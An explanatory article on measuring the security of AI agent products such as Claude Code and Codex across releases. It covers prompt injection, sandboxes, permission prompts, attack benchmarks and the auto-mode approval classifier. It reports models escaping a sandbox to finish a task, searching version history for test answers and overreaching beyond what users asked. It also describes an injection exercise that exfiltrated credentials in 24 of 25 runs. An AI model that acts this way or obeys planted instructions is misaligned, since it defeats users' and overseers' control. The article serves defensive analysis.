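# The security of AI agent products across successive releases

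## What are AI agent products, and how are they protected?

An AI agent product is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as reading a file, running a command, opening a web page or sending an email. A coding agent like Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex can look for the cause of a bug, edit the source code and run the tests. A browser agent can fill in forms on sites where the user is already logged in. These products are useful because of this access, but it also makes them dangerous, since an agent reads text that strangers wrote and then acts on the user's files, accounts and network.

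The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers. The brief's working definition is a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. This includes a chat assistant that runs code and connects to outside services, and a team of coding agents working in parallel.

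Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do if it failed or an attacker took it over. According to Anthropic, better models and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the blast radius has only grown as users give agents more access. "More secure" can therefore mean that failures are less likely or that they could do less damage, and a product can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

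### From request to action

The model in an agent product only produces text. A program around it, the harness, turns that text into actions. To take an action, the model writes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs (for instance, "read this file"). The harness checks the call against any rules that apply, runs it, and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. Because every action passes through the harness, it is the obvious place to log, check or stop actions.

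Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that a member of the public has reported. The harness sends the model the maker's standing instructions, a list of tools and the developer's request. The model uses a tool to fetch the bug report, which is the first untrusted text it receives, since anyone could have written it. It then reads the project's files, some of which came from other contributors or from outside packages. It may search the web for the error message and read pages by unknown authors. Finally it edits a file, runs the tests and reads their output, which can contain anything because the project's code produces it. By the time the model proposes its edit, its input includes a few lines from the developer and thousands from other people.

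Answering email takes fewer steps but carries more risk. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, a message from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions to gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. An email agent already has the access it needs to follow those instructions, because its job is to read the inbox and send mail.

### Prompt injection

That email is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content an agent reads to make it serve the attacker instead of the user. Some writers, including the Forum's, also count a direct form, in which the user types the malicious text. The indirect form, as in the email, matters more for agent products because the user is the victim.

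The attack is possible because instructions and data, including the maker's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page, all reach the model in one stream of text. Labels can mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give the maker's and the user's words priority over a web page's. But this behavior is only learned, and nothing in the model's design enforces it. Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers dealt with it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no such separate channel. An agent also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because some are legitimate. A good coding agent, for example, should follow the build instructions in a project's README file.

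Trusting content because of how it was delivered offers little protection. *Prompt injection*, a documentation page for the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, tells users to treat mail, documents and web content as untrusted even when their own systems deliver them. Planted text can also outlast the task if the agent saves it to memory, because the harness loads it again in later sessions.

The harm an injection can cause depends on what else the agent can do. Some practitioners use "lethal trifecta" to mean the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The email attack needs all three. It fails if the agent processes mail only from trusted senders, can see only a harmless part of the inbox, or can write only to approved recipients. Each restriction also makes the agent less useful, so the Frontier Model Forum describes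 a trade-off and recommends such restrictions mainly for higher-risk uses.

### Careless users, overstepping models and outside attackers

An agent can do harm even with no attacker present, though prompt injection gets most of the attention. Anthropic sorts the risks by where the harm starts.

A user may cause harm, out of malice or carelessness, by telling the agent to skip an annoying check or run a destructive command the user doesn't understand.

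The model itself may take a harmful step that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models make fewer mistakes than weaker ones, which misread situations and make obvious errors, but they are also better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways that nobody thought to forbid.

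Outside attackers use both prompt injection and conventional attacks on the harness, the software that runs the agent. A flaw in the harness can give an attacker access without any manipulation of the model.

These categories can overlap in a single incident. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that had a request to send out credentials buried in it. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. The researcher played an outside attacker, but the instructions came from the legitimate user, so defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect.

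### Where protection can sit

Makers can put protection in the model, in the environment where the agent runs, or in the content and tools they give it. Protection in the model includes training, standing instructions and classifiers (small models that sort text into safe and suspect). Protection in the environment limits which files, credentials and network addresses the agent's code can reach. For content and tools, a maker can vet the outside services that an agent connects to, or give it read-only access to a database. Vetting a tool doesn't make the text that comes through it safe, though. A sound connector to the code-hosting site GitHub will still deliver a README that contains malicious instructions.

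Environment controls work whatever the source of the harm. If a password never enters the environment where the agent runs, it can't leak from there, whether through a careless user, an attacker or a model that does more than it was asked. These controls are also mostly deterministic, meaning that the same rule gives the same result every time. Protection in the model is probabilistic, so it makes a bad action less likely but doesn't rule it out. The most common protections are the permission prompt, the sandbox and the injection filter, and they differ a good deal in how deterministic they are.

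A permission prompt is a dialog that asks the user to approve one proposed action. Claude Code launched with prompts as its main defence: the agent could read freely, but had to ask before writing files, running shell commands or using the network. The pause is deterministic, because the harness imposes it whatever the model writes, but the decision depends on the user. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved roughly 93% of prompts. That doesn't by itself prove carelessness, since most proposed actions are presumably harmless, but Anthropic also concluded that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Prompts also only help users who can judge the action, and most office workers can't read a shell command the way developers usually can. Some products now have a second model make the decision, which is called automated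 review.

A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, that limits what an agent's code can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for Codex, describes a typical one. By default, commands that Codex runs on a user's own computer can write only to the current project folder and temporary directories, and cannot reach the network. The operating system blocks attempts to write elsewhere, regardless of what text led the model to try. Codex's approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask the user, is separate. A user can therefore turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox, though a single option with "dangerously" in its name removes both. Many sandboxes also include egress control, which limits where data may be sent. A sandbox applies its designers' rules deterministically, but those rules can be wrong, and Anthropic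 has had data leave through a destination that its own rules allowed.

An injection filter inspects incoming text for planted instructions before the main model reads it. The filter is usually a classifier trained on known attacks, and it can be small and fast because it doesn't have to do the agent's reasoning. It is probabilistic, so an attack phrased in an unfamiliar way may get through. The main model's own resistance is also probabilistic. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when they had 100 attempts and could revise each one based on earlier results. The 100-attempt figure is the relevant one when an attacker can keep trying.

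### The main products

Several of the products that launched in 2025 have since changed shape, and OpenAI has retired one of them.

- Claude Code (Anthropic) runs on the user's machine and can reach its files, command line and network. It remains current: TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists it among the places where Anthropic's newest general model is available.
- Claude Cowork (Anthropic) does office work in a folder that the user selects, plus any services the user connects. On the desktop, its code runs inside a virtual machine. Anthropic extended it to phones and the web on 7 July 2026, according to Collab365's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work agent for multi-hour projects* (2026).
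- Codex (OpenAI) works on local project files, or on a copy of a project in a container on OpenAI's servers. Its desktop app later gained the ability to operate other programs on the computer, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI drastically updates Codex desktop app to use all other apps* describes. In July 2026 OpenAI merged that app into the ChatGPT desktop app.
- ChatGPT's browser agent (OpenAI) reached macOS in October 2025 as a mode of Atlas, a separate browser into which users could import their saved passwords and history, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* explains. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working. The agent lives on in a browser inside the ChatGPT app, a cloud browser and a Chrome extension, which BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026) lists.
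- OpenClaw, an open-source project, is a personal agent that people run themselves and talk to through chat apps. It can run commands, control a browser and, as OpenClaw's *Security* warns, send messages across conversations and chat services by default. Its documentation assumes one trusted operator per installation. The project was still issuing versions in October 2026, among them OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026).
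- Cursor (Anysphere) is a code editor whose agent edits project files and runs terminal commands. The programmer Flavio Copes still offers a handbook on it alongside his November 2026 guide to Antigravity.
- GitHub Copilot (GitHub, a Microsoft company) has had an agent mode since 2025 that edits files and runs commands from within a code editor. A second agent, from the same year, works on GitHub's servers and proposes changes to a repository.
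- Gemini CLI (Google) edits and runs code from the terminal. In *An important update* (2026), Lyalin and Mullen announced that it would stop serving individual subscribers and free users on 18 June 2026, while business customers and holders of paid API keys kept access. Brethof AI's *Gemini CLI review*, with facts checked in October, found that it also still ran with a free key.
- Antigravity (Google) is the replacement. Its agents can use a code editor, a terminal and a built-in browser, according to Techzine's *Google is fully committed to AI agents with the Antigravity platform* (2026). Google built it into the Gemini app for macOS on 13 October 2026, as Li (2026) reported in *Google Antigravity is now built into Gemini app for macOS*, and Copes (2026), in *The complete guide to Google Antigravity*, covers its permissions and sandbox as they stood in late November.

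An agent product's access can depend on how the user starts it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an office agent, in July 2026. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent runs in the cloud when the user starts it from the web or a phone, but on the desktop it can use local files and programs with the user's permission.

### What a release can change

A release may change the model, the harness (the software around the model), the default settings, or all of these. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 let Claude Code users run a new model in a harness they already had. Version 1.2.17 of Google's Antigravity command-line tool, released on 5 October, changed the harness instead. Mynavi News' *Google「Antigravity CLI」、Windowsのサンドボックスを管理者権限なしで利用可能に* (2026) reports that the tool's Windows sandbox no longer needs administrator rights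 and that common developer tools now work inside it. These changes may well lead more people to use the sandbox, though they don't make the model harder to fool.

Changes to default settings are easy to overlook, but they can affect an agent's security. By default, Codex's web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages. This reduces exposure to arbitrary web text, though OpenAI still advises users to distrust the results. If a release switched the default to live pages, everyone who had never changed the setting would be exposed to more untrusted content, even if the model and sandbox stayed the same.

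OpenAI's release of 9 July 2026 changed several parts of its agent product at once. *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a new model, GPT-5.6, along with a built-in browser, control of desktop programs, scheduled tasks that run while the user is away, and automated review of important actions in connected services. Some of these features give attackers more to target, while the automated review is meant to stop attacks that get through. Comparing the number of successful attacks before and after the release could not, by itself, show which change was responsible for any difference.

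## How can one measure whether an agent product is becoming more secure?

The most direct way is to attack each release and record how often the attacks succeed. One can also count reported flaws, check whether old kinds of flaw come back, measure how long fixes take, inspect the default settings, or add up users' losses. Attack tests mostly measure the model, vulnerability reports usually concern the harness, and losses depend on both and on how people use the product, so there is no reason to expect all these measures to improve together.

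### Attack tests

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the agent does what the attacker intended. The main advantage of a fixed test is that every release faces the same attacks, so the scores are directly comparable. But a fixed test becomes less useful over time. The Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which Gray Swan developed with the UK AI Security Institute, uses attacks that expert testers devised against earlier models. In the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic wrote that its latest models have largely saturated ART, so the remaining differences are noisy. A near-zero score on such a test is good evidence that the old attacks no longer work, but only weak evidence that new ones would fail.

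In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises each attempt based on how the target responded to earlier ones. This is closer to what a determined criminal would do, but the test gets harder as attackers improve. When Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, could no longer beat Anthropic's latest models on coding tasks, the two companies trained a stronger version, and Anthropic warned readers not to compare the results with those in earlier system cards. The sound way to compare releases is to run the old models against the new attacker too, which Anthropic did.

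Even then, the result depends on which model the attackers practised on. In one browser test, professional testers developed attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried the same attacks on Opus 4.8. This probably makes Opus 4.8 look more secure than it is, since nobody had searched for its particular weak points.

Small tests can also produce odd results. Anthropic's test of agents that control a desktop has 14 cases, so the score after 200 attempts moves in steps of about seven percentage points. Turning on extra safeguards seemed to make Opus 4.8 easier to attack (the score rose from 50.0% to 57.1%) because one case went from no successes in 200 attempts to one.

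A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is too cautious and ignores legitimate instructions along with planted ones. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Opus 4.7 in the coding test, and Anthropic defended this as a better trade-off between robustness and false alarms.

Comparing different makers' products is even harder because the makers publish different amounts of data. When VentureBeat compared safety documents from the spring of 2026, Anthropic had published injection results for four surfaces (settings in which someone can attack an agent, such as coding or web browsing), OpenAI had published a single score for one surface, and Google had published none. Even one maker's figures can't always be compared across releases. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) discusses results for Opus 5 after 1 and 15 attempts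 on a different benchmark, so they can't extend the ART figures for 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

### What repeated attempts can show

ART is the Gray Swan benchmark on which attackers beat Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5–6% with 100. If the attempts were independent, each with a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The measured rate of 5–6% is lower, but it comes from a fixed set of attacks, so it does not show that Opus 4.7 resists persistent attackers unusually well. According to the system card, Gray Swan drew the attacks from an existing pool, picking ones that had worked against several models, and did not revise them in response to Opus 4.7. Anthropic's engineering post on containment instead calls the 100 attempts adaptive, which would make the result more impressive.

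The shortfall may also be only an effect of rounding. A single-attempt success rate of 0.05% or 0.06% rounds to 0.1%, and at those unrounded rates, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 5–6% of the time.

The other is that some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks on Opus 4.7 never succeeded in 18 of ART's 19 scenarios and succeeded 1.9% of the time in the last. The average success rate would still be 0.1%. After 100 attempts per scenario, an attacker would have an 85% chance of success in the weak scenario and none in the others, however many times they tried, so the average would be 4.5%.

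The desktop-control test looks like an example of this. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 with extended thinking gave way to 0.46% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 60% after 200 attempts, but it was 7.14%, or one case in 14. Shade's attacks in the coding test were much more successful, rising from 2.34% to 60%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that older model in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt and 63% after 100, which is also well below what independence would predict.

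So a large shortfall suggests that a model's weaknesses are concentrated in a few places. It doesn't show that the model gets harder to fool as an attacker persists. The ART figure also doesn't show what an attacker who learns from each failure would achieve, because none of the attackers in that test could learn from their failures.

### Why vulnerability counts are ambiguous

Attack tests often leave out the harness, whose flaws are mostly ordinary software bugs. One can measure the harness's security by counting its reported vulnerabilities, usually from the public CVE catalogue, but that count depends on how hard people look for them.

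The CVE catalogue gained 48,171 entries in 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026) and more than 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). The increase is probably due to AI systems becoming good at finding bugs rather than software becoming twice as bad in a year. A Chrome update in July fixed 433 flaws, 401 of which Google had found itself, while an equivalent update a year earlier fixed 11 (Business Standard, *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database*, 2026). Chrome is presumably safer with those flaws fixed than it was when they were present but unreported.

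Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) adds the more mundane causes that organisations backfilled old records and that more software exists. A dip can also mislead, since it often means that the people who handle reports were ill or on holiday. In older data, Neuhaus and Plattner's *Software Security Economics* (2012) likewise found that the number of security fixes in Mozilla's software and the Tomcat web server rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them.

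Counting only the flaws that attackers use removes some of this noise. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on that company's threat research, put disclosures at 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, against 127 in all of 2025. The yearly rate therefore rose by about two-thirds, so the danger grew, though by less than the number of disclosures. Even this measure depends on who keeps the list. In July, Business Standard reported no rise in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws.

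Counting only severe flaws has become harder. The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds analysis and severity scores to CVE entries, could no longer keep up, and in April 2026 it began prioritizing exploited flaws, critical software and software the federal government uses. Its severity scores from before and after that date therefore cover flaws selected by different rules.

### The OpenBSD study

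Researchers were arguing about what such counts mean long before AI could find bugs. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate over long periods. If so, finding and patching flaws does little to improve the software. Ozment and Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 paper that became the classic test of whether software gets safer with age.

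Ozment and Schechter studied fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first, covering May 1998 to November 2005. They collected 140 reported vulnerabilities and traced each one through the source code to the version that introduced it. The first version studied already contained 87 of them (62%). The researchers looked for a trend only among these 87, because flaws introduced by later code would have obscured whether the original code was becoming more secure.

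Reports of old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the 95% confidence intervals (43.1 to 72.9 and 17.6 to 38.4) don't overlap. A statistical model fitted to the data estimated that the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws by then. Progress was slow, since half of the old flaws that came to light took more than two and a half years to be reported.

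The results for new code were less clear. Version 2.4 had 33 reported flaws per million new or changed lines, compared with an average of 6.6 across all versions. It had introduced two pieces of security software, which may have drawn more attention from bug hunters, so adding a protection can increase the number of flaws reported in a product.

Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Half as many reports could mean that fewer flaws remained or that fewer people were searching. A longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supports the first explanation. They examined 263 OpenBSD flaws over 22 years and 1,630 Firefox flaws over nine, and concluded that both programs became more secure, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

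Search methods have since improved. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times for under $20,000. It produced several dozen findings, the most serious of which was a flaw, since patched, that let an outsider crash the machine remotely. The code dated from 1998, so the flaw had gone unreported through nearly all of Ozment and Schechter's study period. Its discovery is much better evidence of what the new search method can do than of whether OpenBSD had recently become more or less secure.

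The lesson of the OpenBSD study for agent products is to follow a fixed body of code where possible. That will often be difficult. OpenBSD put out a version about every six months, and 61% of its code stayed the same throughout. A product that gains as many features in one release as ChatGPT did in July 2026 has much less old code to mature. *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity* (Christey, 2006) suggests it would help to ask who has audited the software, how thoroughly they did so, and how complex the flaws they still find are.

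### Recurring flaws, repair times and defaults

If the same kind of flaw keeps returning, the maker has probably been fixing individual instances without correcting the underlying design error. In Claude Code, for example, three separate reports involved project files that took effect before the user had answered the prompt asking whether to trust a newly opened folder. One can learn more about the engineering from recurrence than from a raw count of flaws, but the result depends on how broadly one defines a kind of flaw. It also depends on which flaws people are looking for, because someone who discovers a new kind often finds several examples at once. For this reason, Ozment and Schechter merged closely related reports that arrived within a few days of each other.

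Time to fix usually means the time from a report to a patch. Shi and colleagues split the life of a flaw into more stages: its introduction, discovery, exploitation, disclosure, patch and installation of the patch by a given user. A maker that patches within a day of each report will score well on time to fix even if the flaw had been there for years, an attacker found it first, the first patch doesn't work, or users take months to update. Delays are also riskier than they used to be. A security researcher quoted by Business Standard said attackers took 24 hours on average to exploit a flaw in 2026, down from 72 hours the year before.

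Default settings are easier to check, since anyone can install a release and see what the agent may do without asking. But people can loosen a strict default that annoys them, and in Anthropic's usage data, experienced users of Claude Code auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users. A default also shows only what the maker intended to block, not whether the block works.

### Losses and exposure

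Users ultimately care about losses, but few become known. Anthropic notes that once an injection has made an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. Few known losses might mean that a product is secure, that nobody has attacked it, or that the victims haven't noticed.

Losses also depend on how much people use the agent:

expected loss = number of actions × failure rate per action × average loss per failure.

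Suppose an agent takes a million actions in a month and one in 100,000 goes badly wrong, which makes 10 failures. A year later, the failure rate has fallen to one in 500,000, but people now trust the agent with ten million actions a month. The expected number of failures has doubled to 20 a month, even though each action is five times less likely to fail.

The total loss also depends on the average loss per failure. If the average failure cost $1,000 in the first year, the expected loss was $10,000 a month. If wider access raises the average to $3,000, the 20 failures cost $60,000. If a tighter sandbox instead holds it to $500, the total stays at $10,000 despite the extra failures. The blast radius, which limits the size of each loss, should be considered separately from the average because a product with small typical losses may still be capable of a ruinous one. Failures can also cluster,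 since one planted instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page.

Someone deciding whether to give an agent one more task needs to know the failure rate and likely damage for that task, while a company running thousands of agents needs to know the total failures and damage across all of them. A failure rate per action can mislead if a new version splits the same job into more steps, so a rate per completed task is often a fairer comparison.

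### Why two versions are too few

Any two measurements will differ somewhat, so it is easy to mistake the difference for a trend. A study of code written by language models shows how misleading this can be. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven families, with three successive stages per family. Each model wrote 100 solutions to each of 119 programming tasks, for a total of 380,800 programs. The researchers tested whether each program worked and whether it resisted an attack, and tracked the gap between working code and code that was both working and secure.

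With 50 attempts per task, the gap was the share of tasks on which a model produced a working solution but never a secure one. On this measure, the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot families all got worse at the middle stage and then recovered. Z.ai's gap widened by 4.2 percentage points, then shrank by about 12 points to end 7.7 points below where it started. A comparison of two adjacent stages could therefore show either a decline or an improvement in security, depending on which two were chosen. With a single attempt per task, none of the three families changed significantly at the middle stage.

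The dip may not reflect a general drift in how these companies train models. Qwen's middle model was a coding specialist that did not reason before answering, unlike the models before and after it. A comparison of three stages can show a reversal like this, but it is not enough to identify the cause.

The study measures the security of code that models write, which differs from the security of an agent. The models completed single functions, with no tools to misuse and no attacker planting instructions in what they read. Santos de Moura and colleagues next plan to follow coding agents across versions while keeping the underlying model fixed, so that any change must come from the software around it.

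## Who now approves an agent's actions, the user or another model?

In Claude Code, another model now usually approves the agent's actions. New interactive sessions start in auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether a risky action may run, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode. OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer, though it mainly handles requests to go beyond the sandbox. Anthropic made the switch because users approved nearly every permission prompt and many had turned the prompts off. There is fairly good evidence that the classifier stops more dangerous actions than those users did, but almost none on how it compares with someone who reads every command.

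### How Claude Code stopped asking

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve nearly every action that could do harm. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents and their safety features, records that Claude Code even had to ask before reading files outside the folder where the user had started it.

Users could reduce the number of approval prompts by writing rules. Anthropic's *Identity and Access Management*, a documentation page from August 2025, describes settings that could, for example, let the agent run a project's tests but not change cloud infrastructure. A team could keep these settings with its code and share them. A narrow rule takes little computation and is deterministic, but a broad one can defeat the whole permission system. An agent allowed to run any Python command can write and run a program that does anything the user's account can do.

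Some modes also change which actions need the user's approval. One automatically accepts file edits inside the project. In plan mode, the agent explores the code and proposes a plan, but makes no edits until the user approves it. Bypass mode, which users turn on with the "dangerously-skip-permissions" option, removes almost all approval prompts. Anthropic recommends it only inside containers or virtual machines.

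Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in late March 2026 (Anthropic, *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026*). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called it a "middle path" between constant interruptions and no checks, but still advised people to use it in isolated environments. Only Team customers could try it at first, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that an administrator had to approve it. Anthropic added it to the individual Pro plan in May. In early June, people who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud could opt in (Anthropic, 2026).

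On 14 August, less than five months after the preview, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's advice on isolation had also loosened by 23 September, when *Choose a permission mode* listed no isolation requirement for auto mode and described a sandbox as an extra layer of protection.

Auto mode became the default for enterprise customers sooner than that page suggested, as it still listed them as starting in Manual, the mode that asks for approval. Anthropic's changelog (2026) dates the change to 25 September for customers on outside clouds and 28 September for "every plan and provider". The new default covers interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual, and any administrator can turn auto mode off. On 29 September Anthropic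 extended the default to some automated runs with no user present, but it reversed that on 16 October. Those runs now start in Manual, where the harness blocks any action that needs approval unless someone has approved it in advance.

The change has also spread beyond coding. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It said it would email Enterprise administrators before their organizations switched.

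### Do users read the prompts?

Anthropic's case for the change starts with how often users approve an agent's actions. Its engineering post on the preview, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a rate of 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives 97%. Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted the same way both times, so the rise may mean little.

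Even a 97% approval rate is weak evidence of inattention when most proposed actions are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which does not get tired, approves around 99% of the requests that reach it.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, so they do push back on some dialogs. But a plan is easier to judge than a command, and there are more reasons to reject it. A developer may turn down a safe plan because it takes the wrong approach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for approval, found that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the usual prompt is a raw command on a single line. Some of the gap between 3% and 39% is therefore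 probably due to what the dialog shows rather than user fatigue.

Even an attentive user may be unable to judge a one-line command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorizes whatever the script contains. Of the 290 reports of agents damaging files that the study analysed, 80 involved users who had let actions run without approval and 31 involved prompts that didn't convey what the command would do. Because the study collected only cases of harm, it can't show how often either situation leads to harm.

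Many users got rid of permission prompts, which is the best evidence that the prompts had stopped working. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. About 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Nearly half (49.5%) had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

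Many of those rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. If they cover all users, almost everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote one that allowed nearly anything. If they cover only users with a rule, about 24% of all users had one this broad. OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users on its own staff allowed every command beginning with "python". One had given standing approval to a command that starts another Codex with no restrictions.

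Both companies were promoting a replacement for prompts when they published these numbers, but an independent survey is consistent with them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, most of them Claude Code users. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. So developers who review code carefully don't necessarily do the same for the commands an agent runs while writing it.

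Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve things without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The association held after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The sample wasn't random and the answers are self-reported, so the percentages should be treated as rough estimates. If anything, I expect people to understate this sort of carelessness.

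*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that people may click "allow" out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A product that learned from such clicks would misjudge which actions a user is happy with.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

Auto mode sorts each proposed action into one of three tiers, and only the last involves a model:

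1. Fixed rules settle the simplest cases. Tools that only read or search are allowed, and so is anything that matches a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, so a user who once allowed every Python command gets a check back.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without review, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control. There are exceptions for sensitive files, such as the agent's own settings.
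3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

When a developer asks for a bug fix, the agent can read and edit the code without involving the classifier, which checks attempts to install a package or upload a file.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to block if in doubt, gives a one-word answer. Actions that pass the filter run. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer determines whether the action runs. Most actions pass the filter, so users rarely wait for the slower stage. If the classifier returns no answer, the harness blocks the action.

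At launch, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and nothing else from the session. The harness removed the agent's own explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removed tool output because that is where injected instructions arrive. Suppose an agent reads a file telling it to send the project's passwords to some website, and then tries to do so. The classifier never sees the file, but it does see an attempt to send out passwords that the user never asked for, which is reason enough to block it. (A separate filter checks the tool output itself.)

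The classifier doesn't see the agent's text or the tool output, so if the agent tries to cancel a particular job on a server, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, adding that material made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

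According to Anthropic's November documentation, the classifier now also receives the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it also receives information about the work at risk. The added context should improve its decisions, but a CLAUDE.md can come from other contributors, so the classifier's input is no longer limited to the user's words.

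Much of the classifier's job is deciding what the user has agreed to. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized. A request to "clean up my branches," for example, does not permit a mass deletion. The user can clear many blocks by naming the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, but this approval normally covers only that one action. Anthropic has also kept adding to the list of blocked actions. A June release stopped the agent from discarding local changes or dismantling cloud infrastructure unless the user had asked it to.

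After a denial, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. The instruction matters because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, agents are designed to look for alternative paths when refused permission. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the prompted action.

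Some checks apply regardless of the classifier's decision. A "deny" rule blocks matching commands in every mode, and an "ask" rule still prompts the user. If the harness detects a command that would delete the user's home directory or something equally critical, it asks the user in the terminal and blocks the command if nobody answers within two minutes. An instruction typed into the chat, such as "don't push", is less reliable. The classifier applies it, but the harness may drop the message when it shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

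### How often the classifier gets it wrong

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls in a set of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, a result Anthropic called "the honest number". With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

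Anthropic chose to accept some of these misses. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 but let through roughly two and a half times as many overreaching actions. A stricter setting would have brought back some of the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

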